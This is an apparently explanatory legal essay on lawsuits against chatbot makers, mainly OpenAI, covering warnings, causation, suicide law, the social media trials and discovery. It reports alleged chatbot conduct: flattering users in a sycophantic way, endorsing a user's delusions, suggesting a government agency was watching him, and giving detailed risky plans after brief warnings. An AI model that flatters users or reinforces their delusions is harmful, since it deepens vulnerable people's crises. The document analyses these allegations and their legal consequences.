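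A jury could still reasonably treat a warning in the conversation as worthless if the rest of the reply contradicts it. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as teenagers and asked ChatGPT about risky behaviour. In a typical conversation, according to Florida's complaint, the chatbot gave a brief warning and then a detailed, personalised plan.

Some risks become known only after release, as with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. An AI company can show a warning to every user the next time they open the app, whereas a car maker has to trace the owners of a faulty model. OpenAI explained the update in two blog posts, which are a good way to inform journalists and researchers, but a user whom the updated model had flattered could easily miss them.

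### Terms of use, disclaimers and system cards

In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI relied partly on its terms of use, under which users agree to use ChatGPT at their own risk and not to treat its output as their only source of truth. Such terms may help a company argue about who agreed to bear a risk, but they are a weak warning because they don't describe what ChatGPT might do to users. The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI offers its terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis and gives people no reasonable chance to learn from them how ChatGPT works. The complaint also points out that people can start chatting without an account, before they or their parents have seen any terms.

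The short disclaimer that ChatGPT can make mistakes is easier to notice. It helps OpenAI most against claims about ordinary errors, such as bad tax advice, and less when the error could be fatal, because it does not convey that danger. In a medical study that Florida cites, two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the AI told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

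Advice to check important information is even less useful against sycophancy, because a user may follow it by asking ChatGPT again, as Allan Brooks allegedly did repeatedly.

System cards and technical reports describe risks in far more detail. A company can cite them to show that it hid nothing, but plaintiffs can also cite them to show what it knew. Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report*, which said that the model might produce "advice on committing crimes" when given unsafe input. Florida concludes that OpenAI had known of the danger for years and ignored its responsibility to customers and bystanders. The quotation is good evidence for a claim about help with a crime, but it does not show that OpenAI knew in 2023 that flattery could deepen a delusion.

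A company can sometimes meet its duty to warn by telling experts instead of users. A drug company normally does this by warning doctors, who decide what to tell their patients. A developer who builds an app on another company's model has a somewhat similar role, so a system card might count as a warning to that developer. But a teenager who uses ChatGPT at home gets it directly from OpenAI, with no intermediary to pass on a warning.

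If disclosures become evidence against the companies that publish them, some companies may disclose less, which would hurt the outside researchers who depend on these reports. A company can reduce its legal risk without hiding anything by giving users the same information in plain words. If it tells researchers about a serious risk but leaves it out of the app, it will have trouble explaining why.

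### When a warning is not enough

An adequate warning does not necessarily excuse a defective design. The Third Restatement favors a reasonable safer design over a warning that would leave a significant risk in place. If a company can train a model to flatter users less, it should not expect to avoid liability by warning them about the flattery.

Some of the law favors defendants. Under a comment in an older Restatement, which Florida's courts still use, a seller may assume that people will read and follow its warnings, and a product is not defective if following them makes it safe. A California appeals court held in *Hansen v. Sunnyside Products* (1997) that jurors weighing a design's risks and benefits may consider the product's warnings. That case concerned a household cleaner containing a dangerous acid, and a user who reads the label can wear gloves. It is much less clear how a user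 should follow a warning about sycophancy, because he would have to discount the chatbot's praise without knowing how much of it he deserved.

Warnings are least likely to work for the people at greatest risk. Someone who already has a delusion may decide a notice is part of a conspiracy, and the chatbot can help them explain it away. When government agencies did not reply to Brooks, ChatGPT allegedly suggested that at least one of them was probably watching him. A notice that the user is talking to an AI may not help either because, as Florida's complaint points out, some people know they are talking to a machine but believe it is aware.

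A suicidal person may understand a warning but not want to protect himself. A company could therefore argue that no warning would have made a difference, and it may often be right about causation. But a company that argues this comes close to admitting that the product needed some other safeguard, which supports the design-defect claim. It is also assuming that the warning comes late. A notice in the first week of use might have reached the same person while he was well, or a relative who could have recognised the signs later.

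### Reassurance and the state lawsuits

A company can undo its own warning by telling people not to worry. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), a patient died after taking an antibiotic whose maker had warned doctors of the danger but promoted the drug heavily. California's Supreme Court held that a jury could find the promotion had led her doctor to disregard the warnings. Chatbot plaintiffs could similarly argue that cheerful advertising leads users to disregard a notice that the chatbot can make mistakes.

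The states mainly argue that OpenAI promised safety it did not provide. Florida's complaint quotes the company's claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and alleges that the claim was false and that OpenAI gave no adequate warning. It names both the company and Sam Altman as defendants.

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed in their own courts but used the same outside lawyers and many identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix. They allege that OpenAI created a false appearance of safety through its non-profit origins, an unkept promise to devote more computing power to safety research, and its app's age ratings. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on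 children* (2026). Kentucky had earlier sued Character Technologies, and Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* described its complaint as a template for other states.

The October suits rest mainly on state consumer-protection laws, which require different proof from a tort claim. Florida's complaint includes both kinds of claim, and the state's consumer-protection statute shows how the required proof differs.

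| | Strict liability for failure to warn | Deceptive practice under Florida's statute |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong | No adequate warning of a particular risk | A statement, omission or practice likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment |
| What it covers | Products | Goods and services |
| Causation | The missing warning caused a person's injury | The state need not trace an injury to the deception to obtain a penalty |
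| Knowledge | The company knew or could have known of the risk | For a penalty, the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive |
| Usual result | Compensation for the injured person | Court orders, and up to $10,000 per wilful violation |

The statute also forbids unfair practices. Florida says it must show that such a practice involved a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that was not outweighed by the practice's benefits. This test resembles the risk-benefit test for a design defect, but the state can rely on harm to consumers generally.

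These laws let the states avoid many of the difficulties in the private cases, because they apply whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising, and Section 230 does not cover a company's statements about itself. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, described the penalties as "potentially up to billions of dollars", according to NPR's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*. Reaching $1 billion would take 100,000 violations at the maximum rate, so the total depends heavily on whether a court counts each advertisement, each user or each conversation as a violation.

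The states still have to prove that the statements were misleading. Courts often treat vague praise as sales talk, and OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" may be too vague to prove false. The statement about teenagers is more specific, though OpenAI can say that "helps" is not a guarantee. Florida also alleges fraud, which is harder to prove because the company must normally know that its statement is false or not care whether it is true, and the complaint alleges only that OpenAI knew "or should have known".

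Florida also alleges that ChatGPT's first-person pronouns and emotional language are a false statement by OpenAI, because they misrepresent the chatbot as having human characteristics. The pronouns are weak evidence, since few reasonable adults think software is a person because it writes "I". A chatbot that tells a lonely child it loves him is a better example of misrepresentation. But this claim concerns ChatGPT's replies, not OpenAI's advertising, so the free speech defence becomes relevant again.

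OpenAI says it has built protections for children and keeps improving them. It told reporters that users must be at least 13 and that those under 18 need a parent's permission (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). It also said that nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information, skills or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day. These figures suggest that most teenagers use it in ordinary ways, but they give little information about the small number who spend hours a day on it, the group parents would most want to know about.

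In a statement quoted in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI pointed to its parental controls and break reminders and said that "no system can be perfect". It had also introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter safeguards, in August 2026. That launch may help OpenAI oppose a court order for further changes, but it came two months after Florida sued and cannot make earlier advertising accurate. OpenAI said it wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". That is a fair point about policy, since a court order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors, but it is no defence to a claim that OpenAI misled its own customers.

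## How can a plaintiff prove that the chatbot caused the harm?

A jury could find GPT-4o defective and still award a family nothing, because the plaintiff must also prove that the defect caused the injury. In many chatbot cases this will be harder than proving the defect, because people who become delusional or suicidal often have several troubles, and the final act is usually the user's own decision. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, the negligence and wrongful death claims will probably depend on causation and the facts of each case.

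### What would have happened without the defect

Lawyers start with the but-for test, under which a defect caused an injury only if the injury would not have happened without it. California includes this in a broader "substantial factor" test, in which jurors decide whether the defect contributed to the harm in more than a remote or trivial way. The defect need not be the only or last cause, but it normally fails the test if the same harm would have happened anyway. Courts make an exception when each of two causes was enough to produce the harm alone, as when two fires merge and burn down a house.

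The California Supreme Court endorsed this test in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991). A 12-year-old who could not swim had drowned on a trip with another family. The jurors found the adults negligent but decided that their negligence was not the "proximate cause" of the death. The court rejected the jury instruction that used that phrase, partly because jurors might think "proximate" meant nearest in time or place. Removing the phrase helps chatbot plaintiffs, whose evidence may concern replies that a user read weeks before he died.

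A plaintiff who was already ill can still have a claim. A plaintiff's unusual vulnerability does not excuse the defendant, so a company can be liable for making a depression worse even if the same conversation would not have harmed a healthier person. But the company does not have to pay for the part of the illness that would have developed anyway.

The plaintiff has to compare what happened with what would have happened if the same person had used a chatbot without the defect, rather than no chatbot at all. Each alleged defect requires its own comparison.

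| Alleged defect | The comparison | The company's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The same conversations with a model that questioned the user's belief | He would have ignored the doubts or found agreement elsewhere |
| Emotional mirroring | A kind but more reserved model | His loneliness came first |
| Failure to refuse | The same request, met with a refusal | He could have found the information online |
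| Failure to alert anyone | A timely message to a parent or the police | Nobody could have acted in time |

Allan Brooks has better evidence of causation than most plaintiffs. He allegedly kept asking for reality checks and gave up his theory once Gemini's response cast doubt on it, which suggests he would have listened to an honest answer from ChatGPT. OpenAI could reply that he was already starting to doubt the theory by the time he asked Gemini.

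### General and specific causation

In cases about drugs and chemicals, plaintiffs must prove both general causation (the product can cause this kind of harm) and specific causation (it caused this person's harm). For example, a plaintiff who blames asbestos for his lung disease must show that asbestos can cause the disease and that it caused his.

A chatbot plaintiff will probably need more proof of general causation for some injuries than for others. Jurors do not need a scientific study to accept that someone can talk a desperate person into a bad decision. The claim that months of flattery can cause psychosis in a person who has never had it is much more technical. The experiments on sycophancy and emotional mirroring found changes in opinion and attachment, which make this claim more plausible but are far from being an illness.

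For specific causation, doctors usually list the possible causes of a patient's condition and try to rule them out. For a delusion, these might include drugs, bereavement, lack of sleep and an earlier illness. Chatbot use is hard to separate from some of these. Jacob Irwin's two days of almost constant messaging may have kept him awake until he became ill. But sleeplessness and rapid, excited talk are also early signs of mania, so the messages could equally be a symptom. The order of events before those two days would be more informative than the number of messages.

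### Turning a risk into a probability

Lawyers in toxic-injury cases have a simple way to get from a study of many people to the odds in one person's case. They begin with the relative risk, which is the rate of harm among people exposed to something divided by the rate among similar people who were not exposed. The probability that the exposure caused an exposed person's illness is then:

probability of causation = (relative risk − 1) / relative risk

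Suppose that 100,000 people use a candid chatbot for a year and 20 of them have a psychiatric crisis. Another 100,000 similar people use a sycophantic version, and 30 have a crisis. The relative risk is 1.5. About 20 of those 30 crises would have happened anyway, so the chance that sycophancy caused any particular one is 10 in 30, or 33 per cent. If the second group had 60 crises, the relative risk would be 3 and the chance would be 40 in 60, or 67 per cent.

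A civil plaintiff must show a probability of more than 50 per cent that the product caused the harm, so a plaintiff who relies on relative risk alone needs a figure above 2. The Ninth Circuit used that threshold in 1995 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a case under California law about a morning-sickness drug and birth defects. A lower relative risk may still help if other evidence points to the product, such as the plaintiff's lack of any other known risk factor.

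This calculation has to use the risk added by the defect, not the risk added by using any chatbot. For example, if users of a sycophantic chatbot have crises at 3 times the rate of people who use no chatbot, the probability that sycophancy caused a given crisis may seem to be 67 per cent. But if users of a candid chatbot have crises at 2.5 times the rate of non-users, the relative risk from sycophancy is only 3 divided by 2.5, or 1.2, and the probability falls to 17 per cent. A study that compared users with non-users could therefore overstate the plaintiff's case.

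The formula also assumes that the two groups are alike apart from the trait, but people choose how long to talk to a chatbot, and those who are becoming ill may talk more. It also assumes that the trait protects no one. If flattery pushed some users into a crisis and kept others out of one, the two effects would partly cancel out and the formula would understate the harm. It can miss a crisis that the chatbot brought forward by a year or two. It gives an average, which may be a poor guide to someone who spent 300 hours with a chatbot or who has a family history of psychosis.

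No published study appears to give a relative risk of psychosis or suicide for sycophancy, emotional mirroring or any other trait. These outcomes are rare enough to make a trial impractical. At the rate in the example, 1,000 people given a candid chatbot for a year would have 0.2 crises on average. It would also be unethical to give people a version that researchers thought might make them psychotic.

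A company could probably get better evidence from its own data. If it releases a new model gradually, similar people use different versions for a few days, and the company could compare how often each group's messages show signs of a crisis. This measure would still be imperfect, because a warmer model may lead people to disclose more without making them any more ill.

### When a user dies by suicide

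American courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the legal link between a defendant's conduct and a death. They reasoned that the person who chose to die was responsible for the death, not the person who had wronged him. The law firm Tyson & Mendes expects OpenAI to argue this in *Raine* even if the family proves everything it alleges.

California's main exceptions come from *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). The plaintiffs alleged that the defendants had deliberately threatened and humiliated a man in front of his friends, relatives and business associates until he took his own life. A state appeals court said that defendants who intend to cause serious mental distress can be liable if that distress is a substantial factor in the suicide, even if the person knew what he was doing. If the defendants were only negligent, the plaintiff must show that their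 conduct caused a mental state in which the person could not understand what he was doing or could not control the impulse.

The negligence rule is hard for families to satisfy. The Ninth Circuit applied it in *Corales v. Bennett* (2009), after a 14-year-old died by suicide on the day a vice-principal disciplined him. The claim failed because the judges found no evidence of an impulse he could not control. OpenAI could similarly argue that months of conversation about suicide show deliberation rather than an uncontrollable impulse. The Raines could answer that ChatGPT helped create the state of mind in which their son was planning his death, and that planning does not prove he could have stopped.

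*Tate* fits the delusion cases better. According to his father, Jonathan Gavalas believed that dying would unite him with Gemini. A jury could conclude that he did not understand the nature of what he was doing, but it would also have to find that Gemini's design had caused the delusion.

The Raines' claim that OpenAI acted intentionally could also help them prove causation, but perhaps only to a limited extent, because *Tate* requires an intention to cause serious distress. Evidence that OpenAI knowingly accepted a danger to users might support punitive damages without meeting that requirement. The family also cites the California law that makes it a felony to deliberately aid or encourage a suicide. That law shows that the state can hold others responsible for a suicide even though the person chose to die, but it also requires deliberate conduct.

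*Tate* did not involve a defective product, so a judge would have to decide how its rule applies to strict liability. The judge would probably choose the negligence rule, because strict liability does not require intent. Plaintiffs can instead argue for the ordinary foreseeability test, because if the alleged defect is a failure to handle suicidal users safely, suicide is the danger that made the design defective.

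Florida starts from the same presumption against liability and normally requires a specific duty to prevent the suicide, such as the duty of a hospital or jail that has custody of someone. Its Supreme Court took a somewhat broader view in *Chirillo v. Granicz* (2016). A woman told her doctor's office that she was unwell and had stopped taking her antidepressant, and she died by suicide the next day. The court held that the doctor owed her ordinary professional care even though she was not in hospital, and that a jury should decide whether her death was foreseeable. A chatbot company is not a doctor, so the case helps a plaintiff only after she has established some other duty. The court in *Garcia* might have addressed this point, but the case settled before either side had to prove what caused Sewell Setzer's death.

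### When a user attacks someone else

A crime by another person can also break the causal link, unless it was a foreseeable result of the defendant's conduct. In *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), builders left a bulldozer unlocked on a hill above a town. Young men who had been drinking started it but could not stop it, and it crashed through a house. The California Supreme Court allowed the injured people's claim because the builders should have foreseen that someone might start the bulldozer.

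Florida law governs *Joshi*, the Florida State University case, and the best precedent for the estate may be *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997). A store sold a rifle to a man so drunk that the clerk had to fill in the form for him, and he then shot his former girlfriend. Florida's Supreme Court held that the seller could be liable to her. Her case was easier than the estate's in one respect, because the clerk could see the buyer's condition.

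OpenAI's motion to dismiss *Joshi*, which Law360 summarises, bears on causation as well as duty, because if the company could not have known what the gunman planned, his crime was unforeseeable. Even if the court finds that OpenAI had a duty to warn, the estate will have to show whom OpenAI would have told, what that person would have done, and that there was time to act.

The estate can also try to prove causation through what ChatGPT wrote. According to Rinkerman's summary, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT helped convince the gunman that change can require violence, and told him when the campus would be busiest. The allegation about busy times is weak on causation because he could have learned them by walking around. The allegation that ChatGPT helped convince him is stronger if his messages show that he was undecided until ChatGPT encouraged him. If he had already made up his mind, the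 encouragement may have changed nothing.

In the Connecticut killing, Stein-Erik Soelberg's alleged delusions were about his mother in particular, which makes violence towards her more foreseeable than an attack on strangers. Her estate still has to show that ChatGPT's agreement with them, rather than his existing illness, caused him to kill her.

### OpenAI's answer in Raine

OpenAI filed its answer to the Raines' lawsuit on 25 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes its central claim, that Adam's death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT". The company bases this on what it calls a full reading of his chats. He allegedly told ChatGPT that, for years before he used it, he had several risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts. If so, that weakens any claim that ChatGPT made a healthy boy suicidal.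 It does less to weaken a claim that ChatGPT led him to act on long-standing thoughts, and a risk factor he had lived with for years does not explain why he died that April.

OpenAI also cites ChatGPT's repeated referrals to help. The causation argument is that he did not act on them, so more referrals would not have saved him. But the family's complaint is mainly about what else ChatGPT wrote. A referral in the same conversation as encouragement is different from a referral alone, and the jury would need to see the order in which he read the messages.

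In a passage of its answer that Futurism quotes, OpenAI blames Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, to the extent that anything can count as a cause of the tragedy. 1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* gives two further grounds, his "failure to heed warnings, obtain help, or otherwise exercise reasonable care" and other people's failure to respond to signs of distress. OpenAI says he tried to get around ChatGPT's safeguards. Its terms of use prohibited this, as well as use by anyone under 18 without a parent's consent and any use for self-harm.

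Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming everyone else, and that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". California law on misuse favours the family, because misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI had software that looked for messages about self-harm and a written rule on how the model should answer them, so it expected some users to discuss suicide. The breach of OpenAI's terms is also a weak defence by itself, because a minor can usually cancel a contract in California.

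Foreseeable misuse can still reduce an award under comparative fault. California cuts damages by the injured person's share of the blame, and has applied this rule to strict product liability since *Daly v. General Motors* in 1978. If the person has died, their share reduces what the family receives. The law judges a teenager against a reasonable person of the same age. The Raines can also argue that it is circular to blame a suicidal boy for the act that the missing safeguards should have helped to prevent.

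OpenAI's reference to other people matters because in California a negligent defendant pays only its own share of non-economic damages, such as grief and the loss of a child's companionship. Suppose a jury in a negligence case sets economic losses at $2 million and non-economic losses at $8 million. It assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the company, 20 per cent to the user and 20 per cent to people outside the lawsuit. The company pays $1.6 million of the economic losses, because only the user's share is deducted, and $4.8 million of the non-economic losses. The total is $6.4 million instead of $10 million.

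In California, a negligent company can also reduce its share of fault by showing that a criminal was partly to blame. After an assault outside a bar in *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), the jury put 75 per cent of the fault on the attacker and 20 per cent on the bar. Florida does not normally let a negligent defendant do this, which helps the estate in *Joshi*. But since 2023 Florida has denied any award to most plaintiffs who were more than half to blame, which could be decisive in a suicide case there.

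OpenAI has accused the family of quoting Adam's chats selectively. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. In a December update, it said the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. Both sides apparently expect the fuller record to help them.

### California's law on autonomous AI

Since 1 January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. Without this law, a company might have compared its model to an independent person whose unexpected decision broke the causal link. Nobody at OpenAI wrote the sentences that Adam Raine read, but OpenAI could not escape liability on that ground where the statute applies.

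The statute expressly still allows other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A company can therefore argue that the user would have come to harm anyway. It might also argue that it could not have foreseen how its model would behave, and courts will have to decide when that argument amounts to the defence the statute forbids.

AB 316 may not cover the earlier cases. Adam Raine, Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg all died in 2025, and California courts presume that a new statute does not change the legal consequences of past events. The plaintiffs could respond that the statute only limits what a defendant may argue at a trial held in 2026 or later. The dispute may not matter much for strict liability, because a maker is already liable for a defect that it neither wanted nor understood.

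### The social media trials

No jury has yet decided whether a chatbot caused an injury. The closest test so far is the litigation over social media addiction, in which thousands of young people allege that the design of apps such as Instagram damaged their mental health. The first trial took place in Los Angeles before Judge Kuhl in early 2026. The plaintiff, known as Kaley or K.G.M., testified that she became addicted as a child and that this worsened her mental health problems (Ortutay and Huamani, 2026, *A look at major lawsuits against Meta, other social media companies*). TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, as the defendants.

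Kuhl had dismissed the strict liability claims in 2023, so the jurors decided negligence. MLex reports that they found both companies negligent in designing or operating their platforms, and found that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. According to Newsday, they also found that each company had failed to warn adequately of a danger it knew about, and that this failure contributed to the harm. Ten of the 12 jurors agreed, after nine days of deliberation. On 25 March they awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70 per cent of each and Google 30 per cent.

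Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) quotes Meta's response that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". That is scientifically reasonable, but the substantial factor test does not require a single cause. The verdict is somewhat encouraging for chatbot plaintiffs because the jury found two companies responsible for worsening problems that neither had caused alone.

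On 9 June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed Kaley "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared" (quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). Her finding means that a reasonable jury could reach this conclusion, not that she had reached it herself. Both companies have appealed, ABC News reported in July (*YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

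The second plaintiff's case was much weaker. Daily Journal's *Experts say early social media bellwether outcomes reveal strategy, not destiny* (2026) reports that a Florida teenager, R.K.C., dropped his claim against Meta in July, days before jury selection, and received nothing from the company. Meta said that he opened his accounts about six months before suing and averaged 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and 1.9 on Facebook. Jessica Nall, a lawyer not involved in the case, thought such light use would make it hard to blame a design feature. A plaintiff could try to blame harmful posts instead, but that would strengthen the company's defence under Section 230. R.K.C. had already settled with Google, TikTok and Snap, so he may also have had little reason to risk a trial.

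A trial over two more teenagers' claims also ended without a verdict. Meta settled during jury selection, and Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, according to Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Kaley's is therefore still the only individual claim in the Los Angeles cases to reach a verdict. Goldman told Daily Journal that he would not read much into any of these results before the appeal courts rule.

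The largest sums have gone to states, which do not have to prove that an app caused a particular person's illness. In March a New Mexico jury found that Meta had committed thousands of violations and set penalties of $375 million, and in August the judge ordered it to pay another $567 million. On 26 August Meta settled with most of the other states during a trial in Oakland, California. Insurance Journal's *Meta Agrees to Pay Up to $18 Billion Over Social Media Claims* (2026) gives the total as up to $18 billion, of which up to $16.7 billion resolves the Oakland lawsuit. Meta also agreed to limit how long young people can scroll.

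The settlement is poor evidence that Instagram makes teenagers ill. Meta had argued that social media addiction is not a recognised psychiatric condition, and no jury in Oakland decided whether that was right. Meta also risked very large penalties if it lost. Before the trial, it said that the four states in the case wanted up to $1.4 trillion, while the states suggested about $200 billion, according to The Star's *Meta reaches $16.68 billion settlement over social media harms to children* (2026). The thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

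### What a transcript can prove

A chatbot plaintiff usually has a dated record of nearly every exchange, which Kaley did not have. A social media company may know which videos a teenager watched, but it has to guess what she thought of them. A chatbot user often writes down what he believes and how he feels, and the record includes the chatbot's replies. If a man doubts his theory on Monday, receives praise for it from the chatbot on Tuesday and contacts the police about it on Wednesday, jurors can follow the influence themselves. The record matters more when the user has died and cannot testify.

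The chat record can also defeat a claim. It may show that the user was suicidal before his first conversation, ignored good advice, or lied to get past a refusal. It also leaves out most of his life, so jurors who read 2,000 pages of chat may give too much weight to the chatbot and too little to a job loss he mentioned only once.

The transcript also makes it harder to separate design from content. Kuhl could uphold Kaley's verdict because features such as endless scrolling work the same way whatever is on the screen. But the most persuasive evidence that sycophancy harmed a user will often be a particular sentence the chatbot wrote.

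Even a complete transcript records only the conversation that took place. An expert could run the user's messages through another version of the model to show what a less sycophantic one would have written. But the user would have replied differently to different answers, so the comparison becomes less reliable with every turn.

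## What internal records can plaintiffs obtain and show to a jury?

A transcript shows only what a chatbot wrote to one user. Plaintiffs need the company's own records to show how often the chatbot wrote similar things to other people, whether the company had measured the tendency and why managers released that version. In copyright cases, judges have already ordered OpenAI to produce tens of millions of chat logs, parts of its president's journal and its executives' earlier testimony. Injury plaintiffs will probably get comparable material, but they will also have to persuade a judge to let the jury see it.

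### Records that bear on a trait

| Record | What it could help to prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Other users' chat logs | How often the model showed the trait | They are private, and there are billions of them |
| Drafts of the behaviour specification | Which risks the company considered, and which rule it preferred | The model may not have followed the final rule |
| Instructions to human raters | Whether the company asked raters to prefer warmth or agreement | Raters may have applied their own taste |
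| Reward signals | Which replies training made more likely | They are hard to connect to one reply |
| Test results by version | How strong the trait was, and whether another version had less of it | Short tests can miss what happens in long conversations |
| Launch decisions | Who knew of a risk, and why they went ahead | Minutes may leave out the real reasons |
| Staff messages | Warnings and objections before release | The employee may have been wrong, or outvoted for good reasons |
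| Engagement data | Whether the trait kept people talking, and whether managers wanted that | People also spend more time with a useful product |

How useful each record is depends on the claim. Test results matter most in strict liability, while staff messages and launch decisions matter more for negligence and punitive damages. Engagement data could help show whether OpenAI made GPT-4o sycophantic by mistake or to keep people talking. Any record is more useful if it concerns the version the plaintiff used.

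### How far discovery reaches

In federal court, a party can demand any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case. Judges consider the importance of the issue, the money at stake, the cost of producing the material and whether only one side has the information. California state courts allow requests that are reasonably likely to lead to admissible evidence, but a judge can refuse a request whose burden clearly outweighs its likely benefit.

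A user's own chats are clearly relevant. If the alleged defect is a tendency, the plaintiff also needs a sample of other users' conversations to measure it, though OpenAI can object that those conversations don't show what happened to this plaintiff. The sample can be small if the behaviour is common. If a model does something in 1 per cent of conversations, a random sample of 10,000 will usually put the rate between about 0.8 and 1.2 per cent. If it happens in one conversation in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 would probably contain no examples, while 20 million conversations would contain about 200. A plaintiff who alleges a rare and terrible failure therefore has a better reason to ask for a huge number of logs than one who alleges routine flattery.

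Trade secrets rarely block discovery entirely. A judge normally issues a protective order, which limits who can see confidential documents and what they can do with them. *Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (Wang, 2025) approved terms that OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of authors had agreed for one of the copyright cases. *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, describes stricter arrangements. The New York Times's experts could inspect ChatGPT's source code only in a secure room with no internet connection. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a judge ordered OpenAI to produce a complete dataset used to train GPT-4, but sealed details such as its size.

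In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Debevoise reports, a judge let authors obtain datasets that Meta had used for fine-tuning, which is part of post-training. The judge refused to make Meta produce the raw data because the datasets were so large. Injury plaintiffs who want to know why a model flatters people could similarly request the examples and ratings that shaped its replies.

Under a protective order, the public may also never see what the plaintiffs find. When the copyright cases against OpenAI reached summary judgment in September 2026, Judge Sidney Stein set up a procedure for blacking out confidential passages in the briefs, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues stipulated sealing order as briefing for summary judgment commences* (2026). Lawyers normally need permission from the company or the court to share confidential documents with lawyers in another case.

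### Chat logs in the copyright cases

Those cases, brought by newspapers and authors who say OpenAI copied their work, are before a federal court in New York. Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles discovery disputes. Neither judge's orders bind Judge Schulman in the coordinated ChatGPT cases in San Francisco, but the orders show how a court weighs OpenAI's objections.

The main dispute concerned 20 million ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI wanted to search them and hand over only those that involved the plaintiffs' works. Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample because the other conversations might be relevant to its fair use defence. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains that she thought users' privacy was protected well enough because the sample was 20 million logs out of tens of billions, OpenAI would remove identifying details,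 and a protective order was already in place. Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026, according to The National Law Review (2026).

Injury plaintiffs can use the same reasoning, because calculating how often a model endorses a delusion requires also counting the conversations in which it expressed doubt. But the existing sample would not help them much. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample runs from December 2022 to November 2024 and leaves out temporary and deleted chats. Most of the conversations in the injury suits took place in 2025.

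OpenAI would also have a stronger privacy objection to a new sample, because conversations about suicide or psychosis are more sensitive than requests for news articles. Removing users' names does not make them anonymous if they have told the chatbot about their lives in detail. A reasonable compromise might be for a few experts to score the conversations in a secure room and give the lawyers only the totals and a small number of checked examples.

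On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these logs predate a filter OpenAI added to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected text. Plaintiffs in a sycophancy case could similarly ask for conversations from before and after a change in training.

### Executives' papers and earlier testimony

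In the same March order, Wang told OpenAI to hand over portions of the journal kept by its president, Greg Brockman. The journal had come to light in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World. A private journal can record motives that never appear in official minutes. But an injury plaintiff would need some reason to think that Brockman wrote about GPT-4o's character in his journal, and nothing public suggests that he did.

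Testimony in one lawsuit can also become evidence in another. Musk had accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission, and lost because he sued too late. In May 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the copyright plaintiffs the depositions (sworn testimony taken before trial) of Brockman, Sam Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, from Musk's case. MLex's *US judge in copyright case orders OpenAI to produce depositions* (2026) reports that she found them relevant to OpenAI's commercial plans and useful for challenging the witnesses if they later gave a different account. OpenAI then withheld the exhibits shown to the witnesses. Chat GPT Is Eating the World reports that Wang rebuked the company and threatened sanctions of $100 a day.

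Chief executives often argue that opponents should question lower-ranking staff first. Mark Zuckerberg objected to testifying in four AI copyright cases against Meta, but his objection failed, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Must Sit For Deposition In AI Copyright Suits*. The plaintiffs said he had first-hand knowledge of Meta's decisions about AI. Altman would have a weaker objection in many of the San Francisco cases because the plaintiffs have sued him personally.

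### A witness who did not know

A federal rule lets a party question a company as well as its individual employees. The company chooses a witness to answer for it, and the witness's answers bind the company. In January 2026, OpenAI sent John Vincent Monaco to testify about Project Giraffe, its work to stop models from reproducing their training text. Wang (2026), in *Opinion & Order Re*, found that OpenAI had not prepared him properly.

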